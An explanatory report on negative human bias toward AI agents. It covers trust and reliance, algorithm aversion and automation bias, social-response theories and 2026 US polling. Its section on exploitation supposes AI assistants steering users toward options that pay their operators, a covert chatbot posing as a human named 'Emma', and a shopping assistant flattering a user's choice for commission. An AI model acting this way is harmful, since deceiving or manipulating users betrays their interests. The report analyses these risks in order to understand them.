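# Negative bias toward AI agents and the risk of exploited or misplaced trust

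## What counts as bias, trust and reliance

Negative bias toward AI agents is the tendency to rate or treat an AI worse than a human whose behaviour or output is the same. An AI agent is an AI system that acts as a partner, adviser or representative, such as a chatbot that gives medical advice or a program that negotiates a price for its owner. The term excludes passive tools such as spell-checkers. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner, 2026) uses a wider definition that includes any recommender or decision-support system whose output elicits a human response. The wider definition is relevant because much of the older evidence concerns plain statistical models that hardly resemble a partner.

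A man might tell a survey interviewer that he does not trust AI, then a week later ask a chatbot whether to report a colleague who padded an expense claim. If he was leaning against reporting and the chatbot's recommendation leads him to lean in favour, his change of mind looks like trust despite his survey answer. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026), a review of the psychological literature, cites a cross-cultural study with the same pattern. Participants said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones, yet revised their judgements about as much after advice from either. This doesn't show whether the revisions were mistakes, because the AI's advice may have been right.

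### Trust, reliance and calibration

Trust is the willingness to be vulnerable to another party because one expects it to act well. Reliance is acting on what an AI says or does, whether or not one claims to trust it. The man in the example reports little trust in the chatbot but relies on it anyway.

Everett and colleagues add perceived trustworthiness, which is a person's estimate of a system's ability and character. In the model of interpersonal trust that most psychologists borrow, this estimate produces the attitude, which in turn produces the behaviour, but either step can fail. Someone may think a system able and still refuse to use it because the stakes frighten them, or may call it untrustworthy and follow it anyway. Questionnaires make this harder to see because many published scales mix questions about the estimate ("Is ChatGPT reliable?") with questions about the attitude ("Do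 you trust ChatGPT?").

Researchers who study people's behaviour instead of asking them questions observe whether they use a system, delegate to it or revise a judgement after its advice. Some borrow the trust game from economics, in which one player sends money that the experimenter multiplies and the other player decides how much to return. When the second player is an AI, the amount sent serves as the measure of trust. Everett and colleagues point out that an AI is unlikely to value money as a person does, so sending money to an AI may not mean the same thing as sending it to a person.

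Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the system is and how well its aims fit the user's interests. Over-reliance is following an AI when one should not, and under-reliance is ignoring it when one should follow it. In *Human Trust in AI*, a survey of economic experiments, Irlenbusch (2026) ties both errors to the evidence a person has. Under-reliance is rejecting a useful system despite credible evidence that it performs well, and over-reliance is following a system despite evidence that it is unreliable or biased. By this definition, a person who follows a well-tested system and happens to get a bad answer has not over-relied on it. Usage figures cannot show whether trust is calibrated unless someone also checks the system, because people can use a bad system as heavily as a good one.

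### Competence and aims

Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024), in *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?*, separate two expectations that the word "trust" runs together. A user may expect an assistant to have the skills for its task. A user may also expect it to fit the user's own values and interests, which the paper calls alignment. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) uses the names competence trust and alignment trust for the pair. Both expectations apply to the company behind the assistant as well as to the assistant itself, and the company has incentives of its own. (Manzini and her co-authors worked at Google when they wrote this, so they were describing their own employer's position among others.)

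Their example is a holiday-booking assistant that the user thinks of as a friend who knows their tastes. By design, it favours airlines and hotels that have paid for privileged access. Every booking may be accurate and every hotel decent, so the assistant would pass any ordinary test of competence. The user has misaligned trust, which means trust in a system whose aims differ from the user's interests, however competent it is.

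Experience probably corrects mistaken beliefs about an assistant's competence faster than mistaken beliefs about its aims. A user discovers a wrong booking date at the hotel desk but does not find out about a cheaper hotel that the assistant never listed. Manzini and colleagues point out that developers know what a system optimises for and what checks it has passed, while users mostly do not. Misalignment can also arise by accident. In their example, developers fine-tune a medical assistant on a forum where non-experts discuss their health, and the assistant then gives compelling but unsafe advice.

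Someone who says "I don't trust AI" could mean that it makes mistakes, that it serves somebody else, or both. Which concern matters more seems to vary with the system. Everett and colleagues describe a study of 20 AI systems in which judgements of performance were a stronger indicator of trust than judgements of morality for Google Maps, while the reverse was true for autonomous killer drones.

### The objection that nobody can trust a machine

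Some philosophers reject this vocabulary. They say that we rely on something, such as a chair, when we predict how it will perform from how it has performed before. We trust someone when we expect them to show goodwill or keep a commitment, which leaves us open to betrayal. In their view, an AI system has no goodwill and makes no commitments, so people can rely on it but cannot trust it, and those who think they trust it are making a category error. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher who sat on the expert group behind the European Commission's ethics guidelines for AI, called the idea of trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense". *Keep Trusting* tries to answer that remark. In *Should You Trust Your Voice Assistant?*, Stamatiou and Karakonstantis, like Metzinger, argue that the prevailing talk of trust in voice assistants is misplaced.

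Manzini and colleagues concede much of this, writing that trust that assumes inner states and motives in the machine may well be a category error. But they reply that people can trust an AI in a derived sense, by trusting the people who built and tested it. They add that users often know they are dealing with a machine and still experience the relationship as one of trust, which leaves them vulnerable to anyone who misuses that trust. They also argue that AI systems are too opaque and autonomous to be reliable in the philosophers' law-like sense, and that trust is for dealing with this kind of uncertainty. This last reply looks the weakest, because the weather is also uncertain and people don't feel betrayed when it rains. The appeal to developers is stronger, at least for the holiday assistant, because the company that sold its recommendations has motives and could have acted on better ones.

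*Caveat usor* (2023) takes a middle position. It grants that some forms of trust need a trustee with feelings or moral standing, but holds that trust can also be an unquestioning attitude, in which one stops asking whether the person or object is doing its job. People can plainly take that attitude toward a machine. It may be the form that matters most for the study of exploited trust, since a misaligned system can steer a user who has stopped checking.

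We can measure bias without settling the philosophical question of whether "trust" is the right word for AI. That question is separate from whether people treat AI as something to trust, and the evidence suggests they do. Everett and colleagues report a study in which participants found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon".

### When distrust is bias

Low trust in AI is not by itself evidence of bias. Suppose an AI agent deletes a customer's files while tidying a folder, and the customer takes away its access. Most people would also take access away from a human assistant who did this, and the caution is reasonable. The customer shows negative bias only if they would have forgiven a human who made the same deletion, had the same history and was as likely to do it again.

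A claim of bias needs a comparison in which behaviour is equal. Experimenters do this by varying only the source label, which is what people are told, truthfully or not, about who or what produced a message or made a decision. For example, everyone reads the same paragraph, but half believe that a person wrote it and half that an AI did. Any difference in their ratings then comes from the label. Outside experiments, people get such labels through disclosure, which means telling them that they are dealing with an AI or with AI-made content. Comparing customers of a real chatbot with customers of a human helpline doesn't isolate bias, because the chatbot and the staff also behave differently.

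Yasseri and colleagues describe an experiment by Ishowo-Oloko and co-workers that measures both how people respond to a partner's label and how they respond to its behaviour. The researchers had people play a repeated cooperation game with either a human or a bot, and told them, truthfully or falsely, which it was. Comparing players who faced the same bot under different labels isolates the response to the label, while comparing players who saw the same label but faced different partners isolates the response to behaviour.

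Even a clean label effect does not prove that anyone is being irrational. A doctor and a chatbot may give word-for-word the same advice, but the doctor can be sued or lose a licence, so the label gives the patient information that is not in the advice itself. People may also resist AI for reasons unrelated to accuracy, and Irlenbusch notes that these can include principled concerns about agency and dignity. Negative bias therefore means unequal treatment, and whether that treatment is a mistake depends on what a person can fairly infer from the label about reliability, aims and accountability.

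### Early findings that pointed in different directions

Research on these reactions produced three well-known effects before chatbots became common, and at first sight they contradict one another.

Algorithm aversion is the reluctance to use an algorithm even when it outperforms the human alternative. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) introduced the term and reported five studies. In the first, 361 people forecast how well real business students had done on their course. Some first saw a statistical model's forecasts alongside the true results, some made practice forecasts and saw the results, some did both, and some did neither. All then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine their bonus. The model was more accurate in every study. In a second task, ranking American states by airline passengers, people made nearly twice as much error as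 the model. Yet people who had seen the model perform, and therefore err, were less likely to choose it. Across the five studies, the 741 people who saw both sets of forecasts were among the least likely to choose the model, even though 83% of them had seen it outperform the human.

Other researchers have often taken this as proof that people dislike algorithms in general. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) dispute this reading in *Algorithm appreciation*. Participants in the control groups, who had seen no forecasts, chose the model more often than the human. Most of the studies also had participants choose between the model and their own judgement, which people overrate relative to any adviser, human or not. Dietvorst's fourth study partly answers the second objection, because it used another person's forecasts instead and seeing the model err still put participants off it.

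Logg and colleagues kept the advice identical and changed only its label. In their first experiment 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph, received the advice "163 pounds", and guessed again. Half believed that the number was the average guess of earlier participants and half that an algorithm had computed it from such guesses. The measure was weight of advice, the share of the distance from first answer to advice that a person moves:

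weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

If a person first guesses 143 pounds and the advice is 163, the gap is 20 pounds. A second guess of 149 moves 6 of those 20 pounds toward the advice, which gives a weight of 0.30. A second guess of 152 moves 9 pounds, which gives a weight of 0.45. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it fully. The weight is undefined when the first guess equals the advice.

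Those two weights, 0.30 under the human label and 0.45 under the algorithm label, are the experiment's averages. Logg and colleagues called this preference for algorithmic advice "algorithm appreciation". They asked other researchers to predict the outcome of a similar experiment, and those researchers expected the opposite.

Researchers compare gaps on different scales by converting each to an effect size, written *d*. This is the difference between two groups divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely people within a group differ. Here the gap was 0.15 and the standard deviation about 0.36, giving an effect size of 0.42. (A variant called *g* corrects for small samples.) By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. At 0.42 the groups overlap heavily, and if the scores followed a bell curve, a random person from the algorithm group would outscore a random person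 from the human group about 62% of the time.

Weight of advice measures how far people move their estimates toward advice, whether or not moving is wise. In this experiment it was wise, because the advice was close to the actual weight of the person in the photograph, 164 pounds. If the advice had been 200 pounds, the same score of 0.45 would have measured how far people moved toward a bad estimate.

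Research on automation bias began in aircraft cockpits. *Automation Bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, defines it as the errors people make when they use automated cues as a shortcut instead of checking vigilantly. These include omission errors, in which people miss a problem because the system raised no alarm, and commission errors, in which they act on a false alarm. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) described an experiment in which 80 students flew a basic simulator, half of them with an automated aid. The students who had only their instruments responded far more dependably. In another cockpit experiment, every pilot who received a false alert to shut down an engine obeyed it, though the same pilots insisted in interviews that they would not. In an experiment reported in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, correct software alerts reduced prescribing errors by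 58.8% and incorrect alerts increased them by 86.6%.

The three effects conflict less than their names suggest, because the experiments compared different things. Dietvorst and colleagues measured which forecaster people chose after seeing mistakes. Logg and colleagues measured how far people moved toward identical advice under two different labels, without showing them any mistakes. The cockpit and prescribing experiments compared people with an aid to people without one, so they cannot show that a machine misleads people more than an equally mistaken human colleague would. Irlenbusch, summarizing experiments since 2020, treats aversion and appreciation as patterns that depend on context, not as opposed traits.

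### Following less and choosing better

Distrusting an AI does not necessarily make a user safer, as an invented example shows. User A follows 90% of the good advice an AI gives and 80% of the bad. User B trusts the AI less, and follows 60% of the good and 50% of the bad. Discrimination, which is how much more often a person follows good advice than bad, is 10 percentage points for both, so B is no better than A at telling good advice from bad. User C follows 70% of the good and only 10% of the bad. In the table, each user receives 100 pieces of advice, of which 80 are good.

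| User | Follows good advice | Follows bad advice | Discrimination | Good advice ignored | Bad advice followed | Total followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 80% | 10 points | 8 | 16 | 88 |
| B | 60% | 50% | 10 points | 32 | 10 | 58 |
| C | 70% | 10% | 60 points | 24 | 2 | 58 |

B's caution spares B six pieces of bad advice that A would have followed, but it also makes B miss 24 good ones. B is better off only if following a bad piece does more than four times the harm of missing a good one, which may be true of surgery or life savings but is unlikely to be true of restaurant tips. The result also depends on how good the adviser is. If half the advice were bad, A and B would make equally many mistakes, and with a worse adviser B would make fewer.

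C follows the same number of pieces of advice as B but makes 26 mistakes, compared with B's 42. A researcher who recorded only how often people follow an AI's advice would score B and C as equally trusting.

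## How a bias against AI could be exploited: the theory

User B in the table above follows less of the AI's advice, both good and bad. Whether someone could exploit this caution depends on what triggers it and when it lapses. Psychologists have four main theories of when people treat a machine like a person, and the theories differ on which behaviours change when the partner is an AI.

### Four theories of how people respond to machines

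In the early 1990s Clifford Nass and co-workers proposed that people automatically apply social rules to computers, even when they know that a computer has no feelings. This theory is called Computers Are Social Actors. Its best-known experiment, from 1994, tested whether people are polite to computers. People usually rate someone's work more kindly when that person asks for the rating than when a third party does. In the experiment, students learned 20 facts from a computer tutor, took a test and then read the computer's praise of its own teaching. Students who rated the tutor on the same computer gave it an average of 5.6, and those who used an identical computer in another room gave it 4.5.

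Nass and his colleague Byron Reeves explained such results by evolution. They argued that for most of human history only living things behaved socially, so people react to social behaviour as if it came from a living thing, and experience with computers should make no difference. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the experiment with 132 people and found an average of 5.7 in both groups. Heyselaar concludes that people respond socially to a machine only while that kind of machine is new to them. But the original experiment compared groups of ten, which are small enough to easily produce a large difference by chance, so the effect may have been smaller than it looked. Heyselaar also concedes that people today may assume the two computers share data, and so could have been polite to both.

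A modern chatbot gives far more social signals than the 1994 tutor, which called itself "this computer". Lombard and Xu (2021), in *Social Responses to Media Technologies in the 21st Century*, sort such signals by strength. A face, a gaze or a human-sounding voice should be enough by itself to trigger a social response, while wording, size or movement may or may not be. They also treat responsiveness as sufficient, so the theory would cover a text-only chatbot.

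According to the threshold model of social influence, from Blascovich and co-workers, a virtual character can influence people with fairly crude behaviour if they think a person controls it, but it has to behave more realistically if they think a program does. Zhou, Corbett and colleagues (2026), in *A systematic review and meta-analysis of psychological and behavioural responses*, explain that this difference should appear in deliberate responses, such as deciding to help someone, and not in automatic ones, such as flinching. The evidence is mixed. In about half of the studies that *A Systematic Review of Social Presence* covers, people felt more strongly that they were with someone when they thought a person controlled the character. An earlier meta-analysis favours the model, but Zhou and colleagues object that it combined feelings, task performance and bodily reactions under "social influence".

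The machine heuristic is a mental shortcut. *The MAIN Model*, a 2008 chapter on how young people judge online information, describes it as the assumption that if a machine chose something, the choice must be objective and free of ideological bias. The chapter uses the shortcut to explain an experiment in which people rated identical news stories higher when they thought a computer had selected them than when they thought news editors had. They rated the stories highest when they thought other readers had selected them. A human-like appearance should weaken the shortcut.

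People also associate machines with unflattering traits. *Machine heuristic* (2024), which developed a seven-item scale of how strongly a person holds the belief, lists "rigid" and "superfluous" among the labels for machines, alongside "expert", "efficient" and "fair". Yasseri and colleagues note that people accept AI more readily for calculation and prediction than for decisions about health, criminal justice or morals. The shortcut probably helps an AI only on tasks that seem to need objectivity.

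Theories of mind perception start from what people believe about another's mind. Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007), in *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, collected 2,399 online surveys in which people compared 13 characters, including a baby, a dog, God and a robot called Kismet. The answers fell along two dimensions. Experience is the capacity to feel things such as hunger, fear and joy, and agency is the capacity for things such as planning and self-control. The more experience people saw in a character, the more it would have pained them to harm it (a correlation of 0.85), while the correlation with agency was much weaker (0.26). Judgments that a character deserved punishment correlated more strongly with agency (0.82) than with experience (0.22). Liking for a character correlated with both dimensions.

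Only one of the 13 characters was a machine, so a theory of attitudes to AI needs further support. According to *Uncanny Valley in Conversation*, people typically grant machines some agency but think they cannot feel. *Robots As Intentional Agents* connects this to generosity, reporting that people cheat less and give more when they see a mind in the other party, and feel less guilty about harming the other party when they don't.

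Reliance seems to depend more on how capable a machine looks. In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, 2025), 410 Americans answered questions such as whether Colombia or Germany has more people. They then saw an answer labelled as ChatGPT's, which actually came from an earlier participant, and could change their own. Those who thought ChatGPT more intelligent took its advice more often, while those who thought it more able to feel took it slightly less often. These are correlations, since the experiment did not change what anybody thought of ChatGPT.

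Two other papers reach similar conclusions. *The role of reciprocity in human-robot social influence* reports that influence between people is reciprocal, but that people relied on a robot or computer partner no more when it had been willing to take their views into account. *Drivers and influence of social conformity on decision making in human-AI teams* concludes from earlier research that machines reliably influence people by providing information, but only sometimes through social pressure.

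The table shows what each theory implies when an AI and a human behave identically. Some cells extend a theory beyond what its proponents tested.

| Theory | Liking for the AI | Generosity to the AI | Reliance on the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computers Are Social Actors | Same as for the human, given the same social signals | Same | Same |
| Threshold model | Lower, unless the AI behaves very realistically | Lower, because giving is deliberate | Lower where advice works through social pressure |
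| Machine heuristic | No clear prediction | No clear prediction | Higher for calculation, with no such advantage on moral or personal matters |
| Mind perception | Lower, because the AI seems unable to feel | Lower, for the same reason | Depends on how intelligent the AI seems, so it can match reliance on a human |

If the theory of mind perception is right, people can dislike an AI, treat it meanly and still follow its advice, because each response rests on a different judgement. This fits Zhou and colleagues' meta-analysis, in which people overall liked AI partners less and were less generous to them, but trusted them about as much as human partners. These judgements can change with the AI's behaviour. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, participants attributed both experience and agency to AI agents that played fair, and found them more likeable than human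 partners.

### Why a uniform bias makes people harder to exploit

The argument from here on is this report's own reasoning, not a published result. Numbers without a cited source are illustrative.

Let *b* be the believed reliability of an adviser, meaning the chance, in the user's opinion, that following the advice will turn out well. It covers aims as well as competence, because advice from a skilled but disloyal adviser also turns out badly for the user. The user follows the advice when *b* exceeds a threshold *c*, which depends on the stakes. If following good advice gains *G* and following bad advice loses *L*, both compared with ignoring it, following pays on average when

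*bG* > (1 − *b*)*L*, which means *b* > *c*, where *c* = *L* / (*G* + *L*)

With equal stakes *c* is 0.5. If bad advice costs four times what good advice gains, *c* is 0.8. (This threshold is unrelated to the threshold of realism in the model of social influence.)

Negative bias lowers the *b* a user gives an AI. Suppose a user would give a human adviser a *b* of 0.65, and subtracts 0.2 for an AI with the same record. If *c* is 0.5, the user follows the human but ignores the AI, whose *b* is 0.45. Subtracting 0.2 from every AI's *b* has the same effect as adding 0.2 to *c* for AIs, so this user follows an AI only if they would have given a human with the same record a *b* above 0.7.

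The discount causes under-reliance if the AI's advice really does turn out well 65% of the time, but it prevents over-reliance if the advice only sounds that good and turns out well 40% of the time. Either way, the discount doesn't lead the user to follow advice they would otherwise have ignored. Exploiting this user through an openly identified AI is harder than exploiting an unbiased user, because the AI has to look more than 70% reliable instead of more than 50%. Similarly, if people give less to a chatbot that asks for donations than to a person who asks in the same words, a fraudulent charity will raise less with the chatbot.

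Sometimes discounting an AI's advice makes little difference to accuracy. In Colombatto and colleagues' experiment, participants judged which of two countries was bigger. They were right 62.7% of the time before they saw any advice, and the advice was right 62.5% of the time. Because these rates were so similar, when a participant and the adviser disagreed, each was about equally likely to be right. Participants switched to the adviser's answer in 58% of disagreements, and their final answers were right 63.1% of the time. They would have done about as well if they had distrusted the advice and never switched.

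*Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums* (Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero, 2026) describes the same trade-off in online news. It cites a meta-analysis with more than 190,000 participants, in which people rejected true information more often than they accepted false information. They could tell the two apart fairly well, but low trust in digital media had made them less willing to believe either.

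Their own experiment shows that the discount is not always there to begin with. They gave 405 people true and false health claims as an online article, a forum post or a conversation with ChatGPT. People found the false claims more credible in both the ChatGPT and forum versions than in the article, so the effect may have come from the conversational form rather than the AI.

Even a uniform bias against AI protects users only from an AI, and it can help a human thief. Suppose a bank's chatbot warns a customer that a transfer looks fraudulent, and a caller who claims to work for the bank says to ignore the robot. A customer who discounts the chatbot's warning is more likely to lose the money. The protection also depends on users ignoring an AI they doubt. If a user is so hostile that they do the opposite of whatever an AI recommends, the AI can easily steer them by recommending the opposite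 of its goal.

Except with such contrarians, a uniform bias alone doesn't let an openly identified AI exploit people. The bias stops protecting people if they don't act on their doubts or lose them with experience. An exploiter can use the bias if people's doubts depend on a label that someone else controls, or on whether the AI agrees with them.

### Doubt that people state but do not act on

Suppose a woman tells her friends that she would never let a chatbot near her money. That evening she has to choose a pension fund before a deadline, so she asks a chatbot and takes the first fund it lists. She acts as if her trust in the chatbot were above her threshold for following its advice, even though the trust she states is below it. If the company behind the chatbot earns a commission on that fund, her stated scepticism doesn't prevent it from profiting from her choice.

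So far she is no easier to exploit than a friend who trusts chatbots openly. Her doubts become a liability if she, or someone responsible for protecting her, relies on them to keep her safe. She may skip checking the fund's fees because she thinks she is hard to fool. A regulator may read surveys showing widespread distrust of AI and decide that savers need no further protection.

Mind perception offers one reason why people's stated trust in AI might not match their behavior. An investor may answer a question about trust by considering whether a machine could care about her, and then choose a fund according to whether the machine seems clever. Colombatto and colleagues found a similar mismatch. People who thought ChatGPT more likely to be conscious said they trusted it more in general, yet they did not take its advice more often. However, people who reported more trust in ChatGPT on the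 task did follow its advice more (a correlation of 0.58). A direct test would check whether people who distrust AI follow less of its bad advice.

### Doubt that depends on someone else's label

Suppose a tenant writes to a letting agency about a missing deposit and gets friendly replies from a program called "Emma". The program says that the cleaning charge is standard and not worth disputing. With the earlier numbers, the tenant would give this advice a *b* of 0.45 if it came from an AI and 0.65 if it came from a person. The agency raises *b* above the threshold of 0.5 by giving the program a human name, without changing the advice. Covert AI has already been used outside the laboratory.

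The larger the bias, the more the agency gains from the false name. If the tenant had no bias, the agency would gain nothing by hiding the program. With a discount of 0.2, the label changes the outcome for any adviser that the tenant would rate between 0.5 and 0.7 as a human. With a discount of 0.4, the range is 0.5 to 0.9. Because of the bias, an agency that admits to using AI also loses influence that a silent competitor keeps. If tenants come to assume that every message without an AI label is from a person, the agency can mislead them by omitting the label, without inventing Emma.

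The theories predict different things about how well this deception should work. If people respond to social signals whatever they believe, as Computers Are Social Actors holds, Emma's influence comes mostly from her name and friendly tone, and telling the tenant that she is an AI would change little. In the threshold model, the tenant's belief that Emma is a person matters much more, so telling the tenant should remove much of her influence.

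Because of the machine heuristic, someone could also profit from the opposite lie, presenting a person's choice as a machine's. A shop that wants to clear old stock could have a manager pick the items and put them under the heading "Chosen for you by our algorithm". Customers who think of machines as objective would trust the manager's choice more than they should.

### Doubt that fades with experience

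A share-tipping app lets people watch its tips for free before they pay for anything. One tip in four triples the money staked on it, and the rest lose it all. A simple learning model shows what might happen to a user who starts out suspicious. After each tip, the user's belief *b* that the next one will succeed changes as follows:

after a good outcome, *b* rises by α₊(1 − *b*)

after a bad outcome, *b* falls by α₋*b*

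The learning rates α₊ and α₋, both between 0 and 1, set how much good and bad outcomes change *b*. If *b* is 0.5 and both rates are 0.2, a good tip raises *b* to 0.6 and a bad one lowers it to 0.4.

With both rates at 0.2, early suspicion fades quickly. Suppose the user starts with a *b* of 0.1 for the app and 0.5 for a human tipster, then sees identical results from both. Each result, good or bad, moves both beliefs a fifth of the way toward 1 or 0, so the gap between them shrinks by 20%. After ten rounds, the gap of 0.4 has shrunk to 0.4 × 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.04.

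That does no harm if the beliefs end up in the right place. If *p* is the true chance of a good outcome, *b* stops drifting when the average rise equals the average fall:

*p*α₊(1 − *b*) = (1 − *p*)α₋*b*

It therefore settles near

*b*\* = *p*α₊ / (*p*α₊ + (1 − *p*)α₋)

For the app, *p* is 0.25. With both rates at 0.2, *b*\* is 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.15), or 0.25, which matches *p*. A second user gives bad outcomes half as much weight, so α₋ is 0.1 and *b*\* is 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.075), or 0.40.

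Because a successful tip triples the stake, investing pays only if the chance of success is above one third. The first user's estimate settles below that, so they keep their money. The second user expects to get back £1.20 for every pound and keeps investing, but actually gets back 75p on average. Starting out suspicious only delays the loss. With the second user's learning rates, a person whose estimate starts at 0.1 will on average pass one third after about 12 tips.

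These are averages, and each user's belief varies a good deal around them. Two bad tips in a row take the second user from 0.40 to 0.324, just below the one-third level at which investing seems worthwhile. Over a long run, the first user's belief is above one third about a quarter of the time, and the second user's about two thirds of the time. These figures also depend on both users seeing results while they are not investing, which they can do because the app publishes every tip. If they could see a partner's behaviour only by investing, a few early losses might end the relationship permanently.

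The rates here are invented, although Tan and colleagues have measured such rates in people. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) lists how to model people's expectations of AI as an open problem, so the equations are best read as a sketch.

An operator can influence how much weight bad outcomes get. The app could send a phone alert for every winning tip and list the losing ones in a monthly statement. Users never learn of some bad outcomes, such as the cheaper hotel that the holiday assistant left off its list. As α₋ approaches 0, *b*\* approaches 1 however bad the system is.

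A person who gives too little weight to bad outcomes will overrate human tipsters as well as AI ones. The danger specific to AI is that a researcher who measured this user's distrust on the first day would think the user was well protected.

### Doubt that people apply selectively

A man hopes a mole on his arm is harmless and asks a chatbot about it. If the chatbot says the mole looks fine, he cancels his doctor's appointment. If it tells him to keep the appointment, he says a machine can't judge a mole and cancels anyway. Using the earlier numbers, his *b* for the chatbot is 0.65 when he likes the answer and 0.45 when he doesn't. The threshold is 0.5, so he follows only advice he already wanted, and even a very good chatbot could not correct him.

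Such a user is easy to exploit with agreement. A shopping assistant that earns a commission only has to work out which expensive item he is leaning toward and tell him it is a sensible choice. If an honest AI advised him against buying it, he would apply his full distrust of AI to that advice. This leaves him more exposed than someone with no bias, who would at least have considered the warning. People also resist unwelcome advice from other people, so only the extra resistance to an AI counts as negative bias.

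If people accept AI for calculations but resist it on personal and moral questions, as Yasseri and colleagues report, an exploiter can present a personal question as a calculation. Suppose a woman is deciding whether to move her elderly mother's savings into a riskier fund. She might reject an AI's opinion on what her mother can afford to lose, but accept a "suitability score" of 94% from the same system. The firm that built the system chose what goes into the score and may have left out its own fees.

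## What surveys show about attitudes to AI

The claim that people distrust AI rests mostly on opinion polls. Pollsters ask a representative sample of people how they feel about AI or what they expect it to do, usually without showing them a particular system. In the United States, the answers have become more negative since 2021, and since 2024 they have shifted fastest among young adults.

Every year since 2021, the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, has asked whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that in a survey of 3,488 adults in late June 2026, 52% were more concerned, 37% were equally concerned and excited, and 9% were more excited. In 2021, 37% were more concerned. The margin of error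 is 1.8 percentage points (Pew Research Center, 2026), so chance in sampling can't explain the rise.

Nearly all of that rise had happened by 2023, when the figure was 52%. The total has barely changed since, though from 2023 to 2026 the concerned share rose from 42% to 55% among adults under 30 and fell from 59% to 47% among people aged 50 to 64. Figures for age groups are less precise than the total.

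Gallup and Bentley University ask whether AI does more harm than good. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 39% said more harm, up from 31% a year earlier but close to the 40% recorded in 2023. Among 18- to 29-year-olds, the share was 47%, up from 27% in 2024. But CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on a September survey of 2,051 adults, reports that views do not closely follow age.

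All these respondents are American. Faverio and Kikuchi (2026) report in *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* that concern is lower in many of the 24 other countries for which Pew has figures, so the American numbers are a poor guide to people in general.

### The middle answer

In a poll of 1,000 registered voters conducted from 27 February to 3 March 2026, 26% felt positive about AI, 27% felt neutral and 46% felt negative (NBC News, 2026). On a separate question, 57% said that the risks of AI outweigh its benefits, and 34% said that the benefits outweigh the risks.

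AI has a net score (the percentage of voters who feel positive minus the percentage who feel negative) of −20, just below the −18 of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the American deportation agency. Based on these scores, *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm* (Birnbaum, 2026) says that voters like AI even less than ICE. AI scores lower because fewer voters feel positive about it, but far more voters felt very negative about ICE (47%) than about AI (22%).

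The negative share also depends on whether people can choose a middle answer. The table adds two more polls that reported no middle answer for these questions, Fox News' *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* and ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026).

| Poll, 2026 | What people judged | Negative | Middle | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
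| McClain and Park (Pew), June | Own feelings about more AI in daily life | 52% | 37% | 9% |
| Gallup | Harm against good | 39% | 52% | 9% |
| NBC News, February–March | Feelings toward AI | 46% | 27% | 26% |
| Fox News, April | Opinion of AI | 54% | – | 43% |
| ABC News, October | Good or bad for society | 57% | – | 42% |

The NBC and Fox questions are close in meaning, and both polls surveyed registered voters, only about seven weeks apart. Yet the favourable share is 17 points higher in the Fox poll and the unfavourable share is 8 points higher. This is probably because people who would have said "neutral" had to choose between the two in the Fox poll, since opinion is unlikely to have moved in both directions at once. About two thirds of them seem to have chosen "favourable". This is a rough estimate from two different samples, but it suggests that many Americans without a strong view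 of AI lean mildly towards it.

### Disliking AI and using it

Chatbot use has grown alongside concern about AI. For *Americans and AI 2026*, by Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), Pew surveyed 5,119 adults in February. Of these, 49% said they use chatbots, including 24% who use them daily. In 2024, 33% said they used chatbots, though the question was slightly different.

The youngest adults are among the heaviest users of AI and the most pessimistic about it, according to *How opinions and use of AI differ by age*, by Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026). Among adults under 30, 66% use chatbots and 48% expect AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years. Among those 65 and over, 23% use chatbots and 35% expect a negative effect.

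By those figures, at least 14% of young people both use chatbots and expect harm from AI, because 66% use chatbots and 48% expect harm (66 + 48 − 100 = 14). If use and pessimism were unrelated, about 32% would do both.

Someone can do both without being inconsistent. A driver can hate what cars have done to her city and still drive to work, because leaving her car at home would not clear the roads. Also, 41% of employed adults under 30 use chatbots for tasks at work, and some of them may do so because their employers expect it.

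Polls that ask about trust directly show a similar gap. Quinnipiac University surveyed 1,397 adults in March 2026. Newsmax's *Quinnipiac Poll* (2026) reports that 51% said they use AI to research topics, up from 37% a year earlier, while only 21% said they trust AI-generated information most or almost all of the time. The poll did not record whether people acted on what they read, so it does not show whether they rely on AI more than they trust it. Some may be like the woman in the previous section, who distrusts chatbots and then lets one choose her pension fund. Others may be like a student who asks a chatbot for a first overview and then checks it in a textbook. She would also say that she trusts it only some of the time, and her trust may be well calibrated.

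### What people have in mind when they answer

People have different technologies in mind when they give opinions about AI. *What do Americans think AI is?*, by Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), reports a Pew survey that asked people which technology first comes to mind when they think of AI. About three in ten named chatbots, 8% named robots or science fiction, and 7% named images and videos. Someone thinking of science fiction robots and someone thinking of a chatbot that helps with homework may give opposite answers to the same poll question without disagreeing about either technology.

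In these surveys, the same people were more negative about AI's effect on society or privacy than about its effect on their own lives. In Pew's February survey, 40% expected AI to be bad for society and 16% expected it to be good, but for themselves personally the split was 31% to 23%. In October, ABC News reported that 57% called AI bad for society, while 50% called it good for them. Answers varied most in the Fox poll, where 63% of voters said AI hurts people's privacy and 13% said it helps. Asked about their own lives, 30% said it hurts, 26% said it helps, and 43% said it makes no difference.

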